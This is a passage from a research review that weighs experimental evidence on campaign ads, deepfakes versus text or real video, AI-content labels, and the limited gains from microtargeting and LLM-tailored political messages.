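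There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect if this experiment were repeated. First, the 1.6-point estimate uses 200 control towns, 100 more than the researchers' registered plan included. With only the planned 100, the estimate is 1.1 points and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Second, the ads reached only about 44% of residents, most of them once or twice. For the effect across a town to be 1.6 points, the effect among people who got the ad would have to be about 3.7 points, five times the average for the 2016 presidential ads.

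Still, the campaign was cheap. Galasso and colleagues calculate that the attack video kept 10,541 people from voting "Yes", at a cost of €1.66 per person. Because the size of the effect is uncertain, the cost could be anywhere from about €1 to €6 per person.

Television had an even larger effect in Texas, but only briefly. In *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw worked with Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign to randomize when and how heavily it advertised in different parts of the state, months before the vote, and polled voters throughout. According to figures Kalla and Broockman took from the study, the ads at first raised support for Perry by 5.4 points (interval 2.0 to 8.9), but the effect in later polls was −0.2 points (interval −3.0 to 2.6). Most of the initial effect disappeared within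 about a week.

Two non-randomized studies of actual election results also find that television advertising matters. In *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) compared neighbors on either side of TV market borders in three presidential elections, much as Shapiro and colleagues did for packaged goods. A one-standard-deviation advantage in advertising widened a candidate's margin by about half a percentage point. Total turnout hardly changed, so they conclude that ads work mainly by changing which party's supporters turn out. Allcott and colleagues report that Spenkuch and Toniatti put the cost at $170 per vote.

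Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied races from president down to state treasurer between 2000 and 2018. Ads helped candidates at every level, but much more in races for lower offices than for president. The researchers attribute the gains to persuasion rather than turnout, which contradicts Spenkuch and Toniatti's explanation. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* quotes Sides and his co-authors acknowledging "significant limitations" in what is known about TV ads and election results.

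### Why the small and large effects are compatible

How much voters already know explains much of the difference. By the end of a general election campaign, most people have heard the arguments from the news, and the party label on the ballot decides nearly all of their votes. Referendums have no party label, or a weaker one. In the experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected, messages about ballot measures changed votes by an average of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The average for primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, was 4.5 points, but with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. Candidates for state treasurer have a party label, but many voters know little else about them, so a 30-second ad may be much of what those voters have heard.

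A message also has more effect when nobody answers it. The researchers' videos were almost the whole campaign in the Italian towns, so voters there did not hear the other side's case, whereas American voters in a presidential year hear from both sides every day. The number of ads Americans see does not fully explain the difference, because Coppock and colleagues found that ads worked about as well in battleground states, where people see far more of them, as elsewhere.

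An ad's effect can also fade before the vote. If it halved every two days, an ad that added 0.7 points would be adding about 0.06 points a week later. The effect of the Texas ads faded months before anyone could vote, while the Italian ads ended two days before the polls opened. Advertising late isn't enough to solve this problem in a general election. In Kalla and Broockman's data, messages sent more than two months before election day had an average effect of 2.1 points when researchers measured it immediately and −0.6 when they measured it later. Messages sent in the final two months had almost no effect even at first, because most voters had already made up their minds.

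Galasso and colleagues report that in the 2022 national election, Brothers of Italy, a different populist party, won 1.3 percentage points more of the vote in towns where the attack video had been shown than in comparison towns. The researchers doubt that anyone was still responding to the ads themselves, and suggest that lower trust in the older populists had set off a longer chain of changes. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the study compared several parties and had only 100 towns per video. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence that an ad's persuasive effect can last two years.

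A campaign can bring many supporters to the polls while changing hardly anyone's mind, so large effects on turnout are consistent with small effects on persuasion. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 presidential campaign raised turnout by 7 to 8 points in the most heavily targeted states, mostly through work on the ground, such as home visits. Their estimate doesn't measure persuasion.

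Some of the disagreement is only about statistical significance. A half-point effect would decide a close election, and the intervals for vote choice in the general-election experiments of Coppock and colleagues, Kalla and Broockman, and Allcott and colleagues all include an effect of that size. These studies rule out five-point swings from an ordinary ad, but they don't show that campaigns waste their money.

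### Do the averages hide strong effects on some voters?

An average effect of 0.7 points could come from a 7-point effect on one voter in ten and no effect on the rest, or from larger gains and losses that nearly offset each other. In either case, a sender who could identify the responsive voters would have far more power than the average suggests. All of these research teams looked for such differences among voters.

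Coppock and colleagues compared the effects of ads by voters' party and state, and by the ads' timing, tone and sponsor. The differences were mostly small and uncertain. In the clearest exception, ads for the Democratic side moved Democrats 2.7 points toward their own candidate (standard error 0.8), while ads for the Republican side had no similar effect on Republicans. They estimate that the true effects on intended votes have a standard deviation of about 2 points across groups, so a 4-point effect on one of these groups is plausible but a 10-point effect is very unlikely.

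In the Acronym experiment, the average effect of zero hid opposite effects in two groups. The ads raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people a statistical model rated as leaning toward Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump. The 0.7-point difference was barely statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare registered Democrats and Republicans, but they lacked party registration for 72% of the voters. They chose the model's ratings instead after seeing early voting data. The ads' effect did not differ significantly by age, gender or race.

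Allcott and colleagues found no significant differences by party, between decided and undecided voters, or between Black or Hispanic voters and others. Heavy exposure to ads did not affect votes either. They also tested removing only the ads that campaigns had aimed at people on their own lists, visitors to their websites, or people similar to these. Trump's margin rose by 2.7 points among users who had these ads removed, which would suggest that the ads had been helping Biden. But the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and removing all political ads, including these, had no such effect.

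The Italian experiment found the sharpest contrasts. The attack video cut the "Yes" vote by 2.8 points in towns with few college graduates and by only 0.4 in the others. There was a similar gap between towns with many people outside the labor force and towns with few. But Galasso and colleagues split the towns in eight ways, and a few such gaps could easily arise by chance. Differences between towns also don't show which people in them responded.

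The best evidence that some voters respond much more than average comes from Working America. Early in the 2016 campaign, it ran experiments in several states to learn which kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on those voters. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and experience. But the method worked only in some elections, and the organization had to run experiments to find the responsive groups because it could not have predicted them from the data it already had.

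None of these studies can be conclusive about very narrow groups. An estimate for a tenth of a sample has about three times the standard error of an estimate for the whole sample, and no one has tested groups as small as the two thousand voters who would see each of the candidate's thousand versions.

### Effects by setting and outcome

The rows in this table are not strictly comparable. The estimates from Kalla and Broockman's collection, including the one for Texas, mostly apply to people the message reached. Those from Aggarwal et al. and Galasso et al. are averages over everyone the campaign targeted, including people who never saw an ad.

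| Setting and message | Outcome | Effect in points | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extra ad, 2016 presidential race | Intended vote | +0.7 | −0.7 to 2.1 | Coppock and colleagues |
| Contact or ads in the last two months of a general election | Vote choice | +0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 | Kalla and Broockman |
| Earlier contact or ads in a general election, measured at once | Vote choice | +2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 | Kalla and Broockman |
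| Earlier contact or ads in a general election, measured later | Vote choice | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 | Kalla and Broockman |
| Mail, calls and visits about ballot measures | Vote choice | +3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 | Kalla and Broockman |
| TV ads for the governor of Texas, measured at once | Support in polls | +5.4 | 2.0 to 8.9 | Gerber and co-authors |
| TV ads for the governor of Texas, measured later | Support in polls | −0.2 | −3.0 to 2.6 | Gerber and co-authors |
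| Eight months of digital ads, 2020 presidential race | Turnout | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.17 | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| Six weeks of Facebook ads, 2020 presidential race | Net votes for the user's own party, per 100 users | +2.0 | −0.2 to 4.2 | Allcott and colleagues |
| Attack video, Italian referendum | "Yes" votes, as a share of eligible voters | −1.6 | −2.8 to −0.4 | Galasso and colleagues |
| Attack video, Italian referendum | Abstention | +1.8 | 0.2 to 3.4 | Galasso and colleagues |

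## Survey experiments on video against text, and on fake against real video

Most of the political experiments so far compare a message with no message. To measure what a sender gains by turning a leaflet into a video, or a written lie into a deepfake, researchers show different people different versions of the same message, mainly in survey experiments.

### What video adds to text

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested 72 short videos on 7,609 Americans. The first experiment assigned each of 4,266 people four of 48 professionally made political ads, on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage. The second assigned each of 3,343 people three of 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly chose whether the participant watched the video, read a transcript or got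 no information. The transcript included every spoken word and described the important images, so both versions carried the same information.

The researchers asked separately whether people believed that the event in the message had happened and whether they agreed with its main claim. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, they asked whether Sanders had really said this, and then whether public college should be free. A viewer can be certain that Sanders said it and still disagree with him. In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, Rand, one of the researchers, makes the same distinction about an ad for stain remover, where whether viewers believe the stain really came out is a separate question from whether they want to buy the product.

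| Outcome | Political ads, in SD (95% interval) | COVID-19 clips, in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video minus transcript | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Agreement with the main claim, video minus transcript | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Willingness to share, video minus transcript | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |
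| Interest in learning more, video minus transcript | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Agreement with the main claim, transcript minus no message | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |

Video's advantage over text was about three times as large for belief (0.26 SD) as for agreement (0.08 SD). The first effect would move a person from the median to about the 60th percentile, and the second to about the 53rd. Across the 72 clips, the largest advantage for agreement was smaller than the smallest advantage for belief. Age, party and political knowledge made little difference.

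Video's advantage is "minimal" in absolute terms but large relative to the effect of text. Reading the transcript of a political ad raised agreement by 0.07 SD, and watching the ad raised it by a further 0.08, so the video had about twice the effect of the text. For the COVID-19 clips, it had about 1.8 times the effect. A town council candidate who could previously afford only a leaflet might therefore gain a lot in relative terms, though the total effect would still be small.

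The true ratio is probably lower. Hardly anyone tries to persuade people with transcripts, and Wittenberg and colleagues point out that an article written to be read might persuade better than a transcript. They also measured opinions immediately after each message, so video's advantage may fade. And they asked about policies, on which people tend to have weaker opinions than on candidates. In an earlier paper with the same title, Wittenberg, Berinsky and colleagues (2020) reported that, in a similar experiment with 4,808 people, video raised belief by only 0.11 SD and made political messages no more persuasive.

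Those clips were ordinary footage. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) describes a preregistered test of an AI-generated video. Participants in survey experiments on foreign policy usually read a short scenario and then say what their country should do. The researchers compared a short text of this kind with a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and an AI-generated video. Contrary to their expectations, the video neither produced the strongest emotions nor changed policy preferences the most. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images.

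All three longer versions beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness. The extra detail seems to have mattered more than the moving pictures, so a sender who compares a generated video only with a one-paragraph post will overestimate the effect of video. The result doesn't rule out a small advantage for video. Detecting an advantage of 0.08 SD takes about 2,450 people in each group if each person sees a single message.

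Video's advantage over text may come more from attracting attention than from persuading those who watch. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this possibility, since people scrolling through a feed may stop for a video and skip a text. Suppose one user in ten reads a text post and three in ten watch a video. With the effects measured for political ads, the text would move the average user by 0.007 SD and the video by 0.045, more than six times as much. Attention would account for a factor of three and the format for a factor of about two. Tappin, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a small advantage could grow quickly on platforms such as TikTok, where a video can reach many more people than a text.

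### What fabrication adds to a lie

None of the 72 clips was a deepfake, but Hendrix (2021), in *Researchers*, pointed out that some news coverage took the results to mean that deepfakes are less of a concern. Rand told Hendrix that the research had left him less worried about deepfakes, but "not not worried".

The results for genuine video give a rough idea of what a perfect fake could achieve. A fake that nobody can tell from real footage should increase belief by about 0.26 to 0.28 SD more than the same content in writing. The small effects on agreement with policy claims may understate what a fake scandal can do. A viewer can believe that Sanders called for free college and still disagree with him, but believing that a mayor took a bribe is itself a reason to vote for someone else.

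Early deepfake experiments often compared deepfakes with genuine video rather than with the same lie in another form. In Dobber and co-authors (2021), people rated a Christian politician more negatively after seeing a deepfake that discredited him, according to *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025). The experiment showed that a deepfake can hurt a politician, but the same lie in writing might have hurt him as much.

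Barari, Lucas and Munger made the more useful comparison in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. In the fall of 2020, they showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Most versions also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a text or a skit by an impersonator. Other participants saw an attack ad or no fake news.

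In *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, Gaskell reports that the video deceived 42% of people, the audio 44% and the text 42%. If participants were split equally among the six versions of the feed, the 95% interval for the difference between video and text is about −4 to 4 percentage points. The deepfake lowered opinions of Warren only slightly more than the other fakes did. These are good estimates for 2020, when Barari and colleagues needed industry partners and a professional actor to make their deepfakes. Today's fakes are better and could have a larger advantage over text.

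### False captions, cheap edits and deepfakes

A propagandist can also put a false caption on a genuine video, at no cost. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared this with written lies and AI-generated still images in an experiment with 982 Americans. The two false stories were that a missile had hit flight MH370, the airliner that disappeared in 2014, and that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky had agreed on peace.

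For the missile story, all three forms were equally credible. For the peace story, real footage out of context was more credible than text and made people more likely to want to engage with it. The AI images rarely did better than the text or the real footage. Hameleers and van der Meer collected these data in December 2023 and did not test generated video, so the study offers little evidence on how current video models compare with text. It shows that a fake has to compete with real footage already available. With nine groups of about 110 people each, the experiment could also have missed modest differences.

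Weikmann and colleagues compared a deepfake with simpler tricks. In the spring of 2023, they showed each of 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All four used an interview in which she spoke about Christian values in Europe. One version had an accurate caption, and the other three had a caption falsely saying she had admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome.

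One of these three versions was the unchanged interview. Another was a "cheapfake", a video altered with simple editing. The researchers added von der Leyen's own words about Christian refugees, taken from other interviews. For the deepfake, a voice imitator recorded a new statement and an app changed her lip movements to match. The table shows the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version of the post | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favors Christian refugees | Rating of her integrity |
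|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The article gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals and the overall average fit only 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

Compared with the accurate post, the deepfake raised belief in the false claim by 0.54 points (interval 0.05 to 1.04) and lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity by 0.52 points (interval 0.06 to 0.98). The false caption alone raised belief by 0.40 points and lowered her integrity rating by 0.21, but neither change was statistically significant. The deepfake's effect was therefore larger than the caption's by 0.14 points for belief and 0.31 for integrity, but neither difference was significant,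 and the intervals extend about half a point either way. The cheapfake, which used no AI, raised belief slightly more than the deepfake did.

Participants found the deepfake the least credible of the four posts, but it still affected what they believed about von der Leyen. Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that a version's credibility explained its effect on belief, so a clumsy fake may do some harm even when many viewers doubt it. However, the effect appeared on only one of four questions about false beliefs, and not on the three about the EU and its policies in general. That one question nearly repeated what the video said, so some participants may have been recalling the post rather than stating an opinion. A better deepfake, with an imitated voice, might have done more damage.

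Weikmann and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dan (2025) with an invented politician, whose reputation suffered whether the fake was cheap or sophisticated.

### "As persuasive as real video"

*Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026), a report from Utah Valley University, compared AI-generated videos with real ones making the same arguments. The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented housing assistance measure, showed each one video for or against it, and asked again. Both kinds of video changed opinions by about the same amount, with no statistically significant difference. The university announced the result under the title *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026).

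The study is too small to support that headline. The report gives no effect size or confidence interval, but the sample size indicates how precise the result could be. With 316 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD. Even if the observed difference had been zero, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.16 to 0.16 SD. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, watching a political ad had an effect of about 0.15 SD compared with getting no message. If the effects here were similar, the data could fit a generated video that persuaded almost nobody or one twice as persuasive as the real video.

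The way Amacher and colleagues measured influence is a larger problem. They took the absolute difference between the two answers, so a person who turned against the measure after watching a video in favor of it counted as influenced. People also give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so two videos that persuaded nobody would have produced the same result. The study had no group without a video to show how often answers change in this way.

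The study is more informative about whether people can recognize generated video. When told that their video might be a deepfake, only 16.4% of those who had seen one identified it, while 58.7% thought it was real. Across the real and fake videos, 19.3% of participants answered "deepfake". If the groups were of equal size, about 22% of those who saw a real video called it fake, so participants were no better than chance at telling the two apart. Those who said they knew a lot about deepfakes did no better than those who said they knew nothing.

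Even if a larger study confirmed the headline result, it would show only that generated video is as persuasive as real video. The candidate with the thousand versions could then use a digital copy instead of a camera crew without losing persuasive power, but would have no reason to expect the copy to win more votes than the original ad. The result also wouldn't show how much more a propagandist gains from a deepfake than from telling the same lie by other means.

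### Discounting a message and punishing its sender

Some AI-generated videos are labeled as such. At least 29 American states restrict AI in campaign ads, and most of these require a label only if an ad shows a candidate doing or saying something they did not, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

People who learn that AI made a message may discount it, meaning its claims change their minds less. They may also punish the sender by thinking less of whoever is behind it. For example, a candidate might run a labeled AI ad accusing a rival of corruption. If viewers discount the ad, it hurts the rival less. The candidate loses support if viewers punish the sender, though the ad may still hurt the rival as much as before. An anonymous propagandist has no reputation to lose, so only discounting is a concern.

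People seem to discount written arguments only a little when they are labeled as AI-generated. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write arguments for four policies that few people have firm opinions about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some of their 1,601 participants that an expert AI model had written the text, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

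Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have reduced the text's effect by more than about a fifth. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the label naming a human expert. This difference was not significant (interval −2.89 to 0.80), though it was larger among older people. Calling the AI an "expert" may have made the text with the AI label more persuasive.

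A study of video ads for candidates had a different result. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two ads for an invented mayoral candidate. Both used the same script, but in one, AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Participants recorded their reactions as they watched one of the ads, with or without a notice that it "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Approval of the message fell sharply when the notice appeared, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The notice made viewers more distrustful even when the ad contained no AI content. Larger type reduced trust more, and many people missed the notice when it was in small type.

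Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. In the labels, "manipulated" suggests deceit, while "expert AI model" suggests competence. Readers can judge a policy argument without knowing who wrote it, but viewers who like a candidate's face and voice need to know that they are real. Approval during an ad is also a different measure from change of opinion afterward. The consultants' foundation has an interest in the result, since its members make political ads and have to label them.

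An experiment by Scott Brennen and a team at New York University gives more direct evidence that viewers punish senders. The team showed people ads for invented candidates, as Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The more than 1,000 participants found the candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when the ads carried AI labels, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Viewers of attack ads were more likely to turn against the sponsor than against the target, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

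Established parties may not suffer this penalty. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. In the first, people generally disliked AI in campaigns, but they objected far more to deception, such as impersonating an opponent, than to using AI to reach voters or run the campaign office. In the third, with 4,451 people, some participants learned that Democrats had used AI to deceive, others that Republicans had, and a control group learned nothing. The party's favorability did not fall significantly among its supporters or its opponents. Learning about deceptive uses did increase support for strict regulation, including a ban on developing AI.

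Each comparison within a group of partisans had about 500 people per condition, enough to detect a drop of about 0.18 SD most of the time, so a smaller penalty could exist. Participants also read about AI use rather than watching a labeled ad. The conflict with the New York experiment can be explained by how familiar people were with the subject. Americans have known the two parties all their lives, but everything viewers knew about the invented candidates came from the ads, including the labels. The same difference helps to explain why ordinary ads do more for obscure candidates than for presidential ones. It suggests that AI labels would do the most harm to little-known candidates, who also have the most to gain from cheap video.

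Even a small penalty could outweigh the benefit of switching to generated ads, which was only 0.1 percentage points in the opening example.

AI labels may do less harm to commercial ads. The research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads and found no decline in any measure of performance, although the labels made more viewers aware that AI had made the ads, according to TV Technology's *Study*. The firm limits this conclusion to well-made ads.

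### Whether labeled deepfakes still influence viewers

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how a deepfake affects people who are told beforehand that it is fake. In their first two experiments, an invented local official, John Carter, appeared to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. A control group watched the genuine version, with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

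In the second experiment, with 275 people, the average rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, and 2.18 among those who saw the genuine video. With a warning, the deepfake's average was 0.62, so the warning removed about 60% of its effect. The remaining effect was 0.60 SD, with a wide interval (0.14 to 1.05) because the two groups had only 34 to 48 people. In the first experiment, which had larger groups, the average rating was 0.96 SD higher for the deepfake with a warning than for the control video (interval 0.64 to 1.28). Even participants who said they believed the warning tended to rely on what Carter had said.

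A general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced the deepfake's effect about as much as the specific warning, but it also made people doubt the genuine video. When participants saw the reminder before that video, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49. This could benefit a politician who claims that a real recording is fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* suggests that giving viewers further reasons to distrust the person on screen does not make a specific warning more effective.

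Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may explain part of the remaining influence. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter apart from the video, and some may have judged his guilt as they would judge a character in a film. Voters who already know about a politician have other information to rely on when they learn that a video is fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments also have no written baseline. Earlier research they cite shows that people continue to rely on information after learning that it is false, whether or not it came from a video. To find out whether deepfakes are harder to correct than text, researchers would have to give another group Carter's confession in writing, with the same warning. The closest evidence is from Hameleers and van der Meer, who added fact-checks to some of their false stories. The fact-checks reduced the stories' credibility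 by about the same amount for text, AI images and real video taken out of context.

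## Experiments on tailoring messages and on choosing the best of many

A candidate with a thousand generated videos could show each voter the one most likely to persuade them, or test all thousand and show everyone the most persuasive one. Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages, while choosing the best video can help even if everyone responds the same way.

### Matching ready-made ads to groups

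Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested microtargeting with video ads in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). According to MIT News, more than 23,000 Americans first got basic information about a policy (an immigration bill or a universal basic income) or watched one of many ads about it. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicts which ad works best on which kind of person. Of 5,000 new participants, some then saw a random ad, some saw the ad that had done best overall, and some saw the ad the model picked for people like them.

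Ads that the model picked using one characteristic, such as party, had a 70% larger effect on support for the policy than the best single ad. They also beat random ads, but the best single ad is the better baseline because a competent campaign that could not target would run it. If the same gain applied to the candidate's ordinary ad, its effect would rise from 0.7 points to about 1.2.

This large gain differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

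Choosing ads by as many as four characteristics, including age, ideology and moral values, worked no better than choosing by one. The other characteristics may not affect which ad works best, or even 23,000 people may have been too few to show how they do. If there were ten ads for each policy and each of the four characteristics had three possible values, only about 14 people with any given combination of characteristics would have seen any given ad. A model can also use data from similar combinations, but it cannot learn much from 14 people. Either way, the gain that Tappin and colleagues measured requires two or three versions of an ad, which many campaigns could afford before generated video existed.

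*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used a similar design during the 2020 presidential race, with five ads attacking Joe Biden. Letting a model choose the ad had a large effect among voters aligned with neither party and a negligible one among partisans. The large effect is probably an overestimate because the sample included only 586 unaligned voters.

### Messages that AI writes for one person

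A campaign that microtargets can only pick from the ads it has. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, instead had GPT-4 write a new 200-word argument for each participant. For one group, the model's instructions included one to nine facts about the person, such as age, education, religion and party. For a second group, the facts were false, and for a third, GPT-4 wrote the best argument it could without personal information. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of text moved support compared with a control group.

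| Issue | Untailored text | Text tailored to the person | Text tailored to false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored text did slightly worse than the untailored one, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to 0.9 points, calculated from the p-value). Tailoring is therefore unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about 15% in this experiment. Adding more facts about the person made no significant difference.

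Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may not depend on who is reading. GPT-4's messages may have reflected wrong assumptions about what particular groups believe, or relied on stereotypes that put people off. Better models could fix the second and third problems but not the first. The researchers Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as proof that AI can't improve personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and they expect later models or other methods to show an advantage.

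Argyle and co-authors (2025) got a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Their AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and they found no evidence that customized messages did better than a single generic one.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon et al., 2024) reached the opposite conclusion. In four studies, people found political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality, and generative AI could automate the tailoring. The effects were small. The researchers estimated that showing 100,000 people a perfectly matched ad would persuade 2,490 more of them than showing them an ad with a typical mismatch, and 11,405 more than showing them the worst-matched ad.

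Two differences in method explain much of the conflict. In Simchon and co-authors' estimate, an ad counts as persuading people if they rate its persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale. Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions on the issue itself, and a viewer can admire an ad without changing their opinion. The baselines also differ. In the GPT-4 experiment, text tailored to the wrong person had half the effect of untailored text. A study that compares matched messages with mismatched ones can therefore find an advantage even if matched messages work no better than a good generic one. This problem is most severe for the figure of 11,405, because its baseline is the worst match, which no campaign would deliberately choose.

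Telling people that an ad is tailored to them does not seem to protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political ads in three studies, and the ads kept their persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

A much larger experiment suggests that tailoring has a real but small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with AI models that tried to change their minds on political issues. To personalize the conversations, the researchers gave the model each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labeled with personal data, or had a second model use such data to choose among possible replies. Personalization added 0.43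 percentage points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the studies.

The average conversation in these experiments moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization increased that effect by about 5%. The experiments with GPT-4 texts were too small to detect a gain of that size. In the earlier cost comparison, a 5% gain would cover the cost of generating a thousand versions if every first attempt was usable, but not if each version took five attempts. The gain might be larger for video, because a chatbot that starts with no data about people still learns about them from what they type, while a video gets no information from its viewers.

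The most personal kind of tailoring in these studies had no measurable effect. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents one of three descriptions of life in 2050 with and without strong climate policy. The first was a factual report, and the second was an AI-generated letter from a stranger living in 2050. The third was a letter the AI wrote as the parent's own child, grown up, after the parent entered the child's name, age, gender and location and chose a picture.

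Both letters made parents feel more sympathy for people living in 2050. But compared with the report, neither significantly changed support for a package of climate policies or the share of parents who gave a $0.50 bonus to a reforestation charity. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's. On the seven-point scale for policy support, the difference was −0.04, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.2. Parents who read either letter also thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did, which may have offset the added sympathy.

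The analysis included only the 1,654 parents who read both versions of the future: 659 with the report, 515 with the stranger's letter and 480 with the child's. If the groups began at equal size, about 82% finished the report and 59% finished their own child's letter. The parents who finished may have differed between groups, so the comparison is not fully randomized. These completion rates are also no evidence that personalization held people's attention.

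### The dispute over personality-matched Facebook ads

The best-known evidence for psychological tailoring comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell, 2017), which describes three real Facebook ad campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook does not let advertisers select introverts or extraverts directly, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages popular with one group or the other. For a beauty retailer, they made a lively ad for extraverts and a quieter one for introverts, and showed both ads to both groups. Across the campaigns, ads that matched the audience's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ads.

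Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. Its software selected who saw which ad within each audience, so it could have shown the matching ad to people who were more likely to buy anyway. Matz and her colleagues replied that this selection was highly unlikely to explain their results.

The reply is partly convincing for the beauty ads. If the software had found better customers for only one of them, that ad should have done better with both audiences, and matching would have shown no advantage. But the software could also have found the keenest shoppers among the extraverts for the lively ad and among the introverts for the quieter one, which would look the same as a true effect of matching. Without random assignment, nobody can tell how much of the 50% came from the ads.

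Randomized studies give some support to the idea that tailoring makes messages more persuasive, though not to the size of the effect. According to the research review in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), matching political ads to personality made them more persuasive in two experiments from *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (2022).

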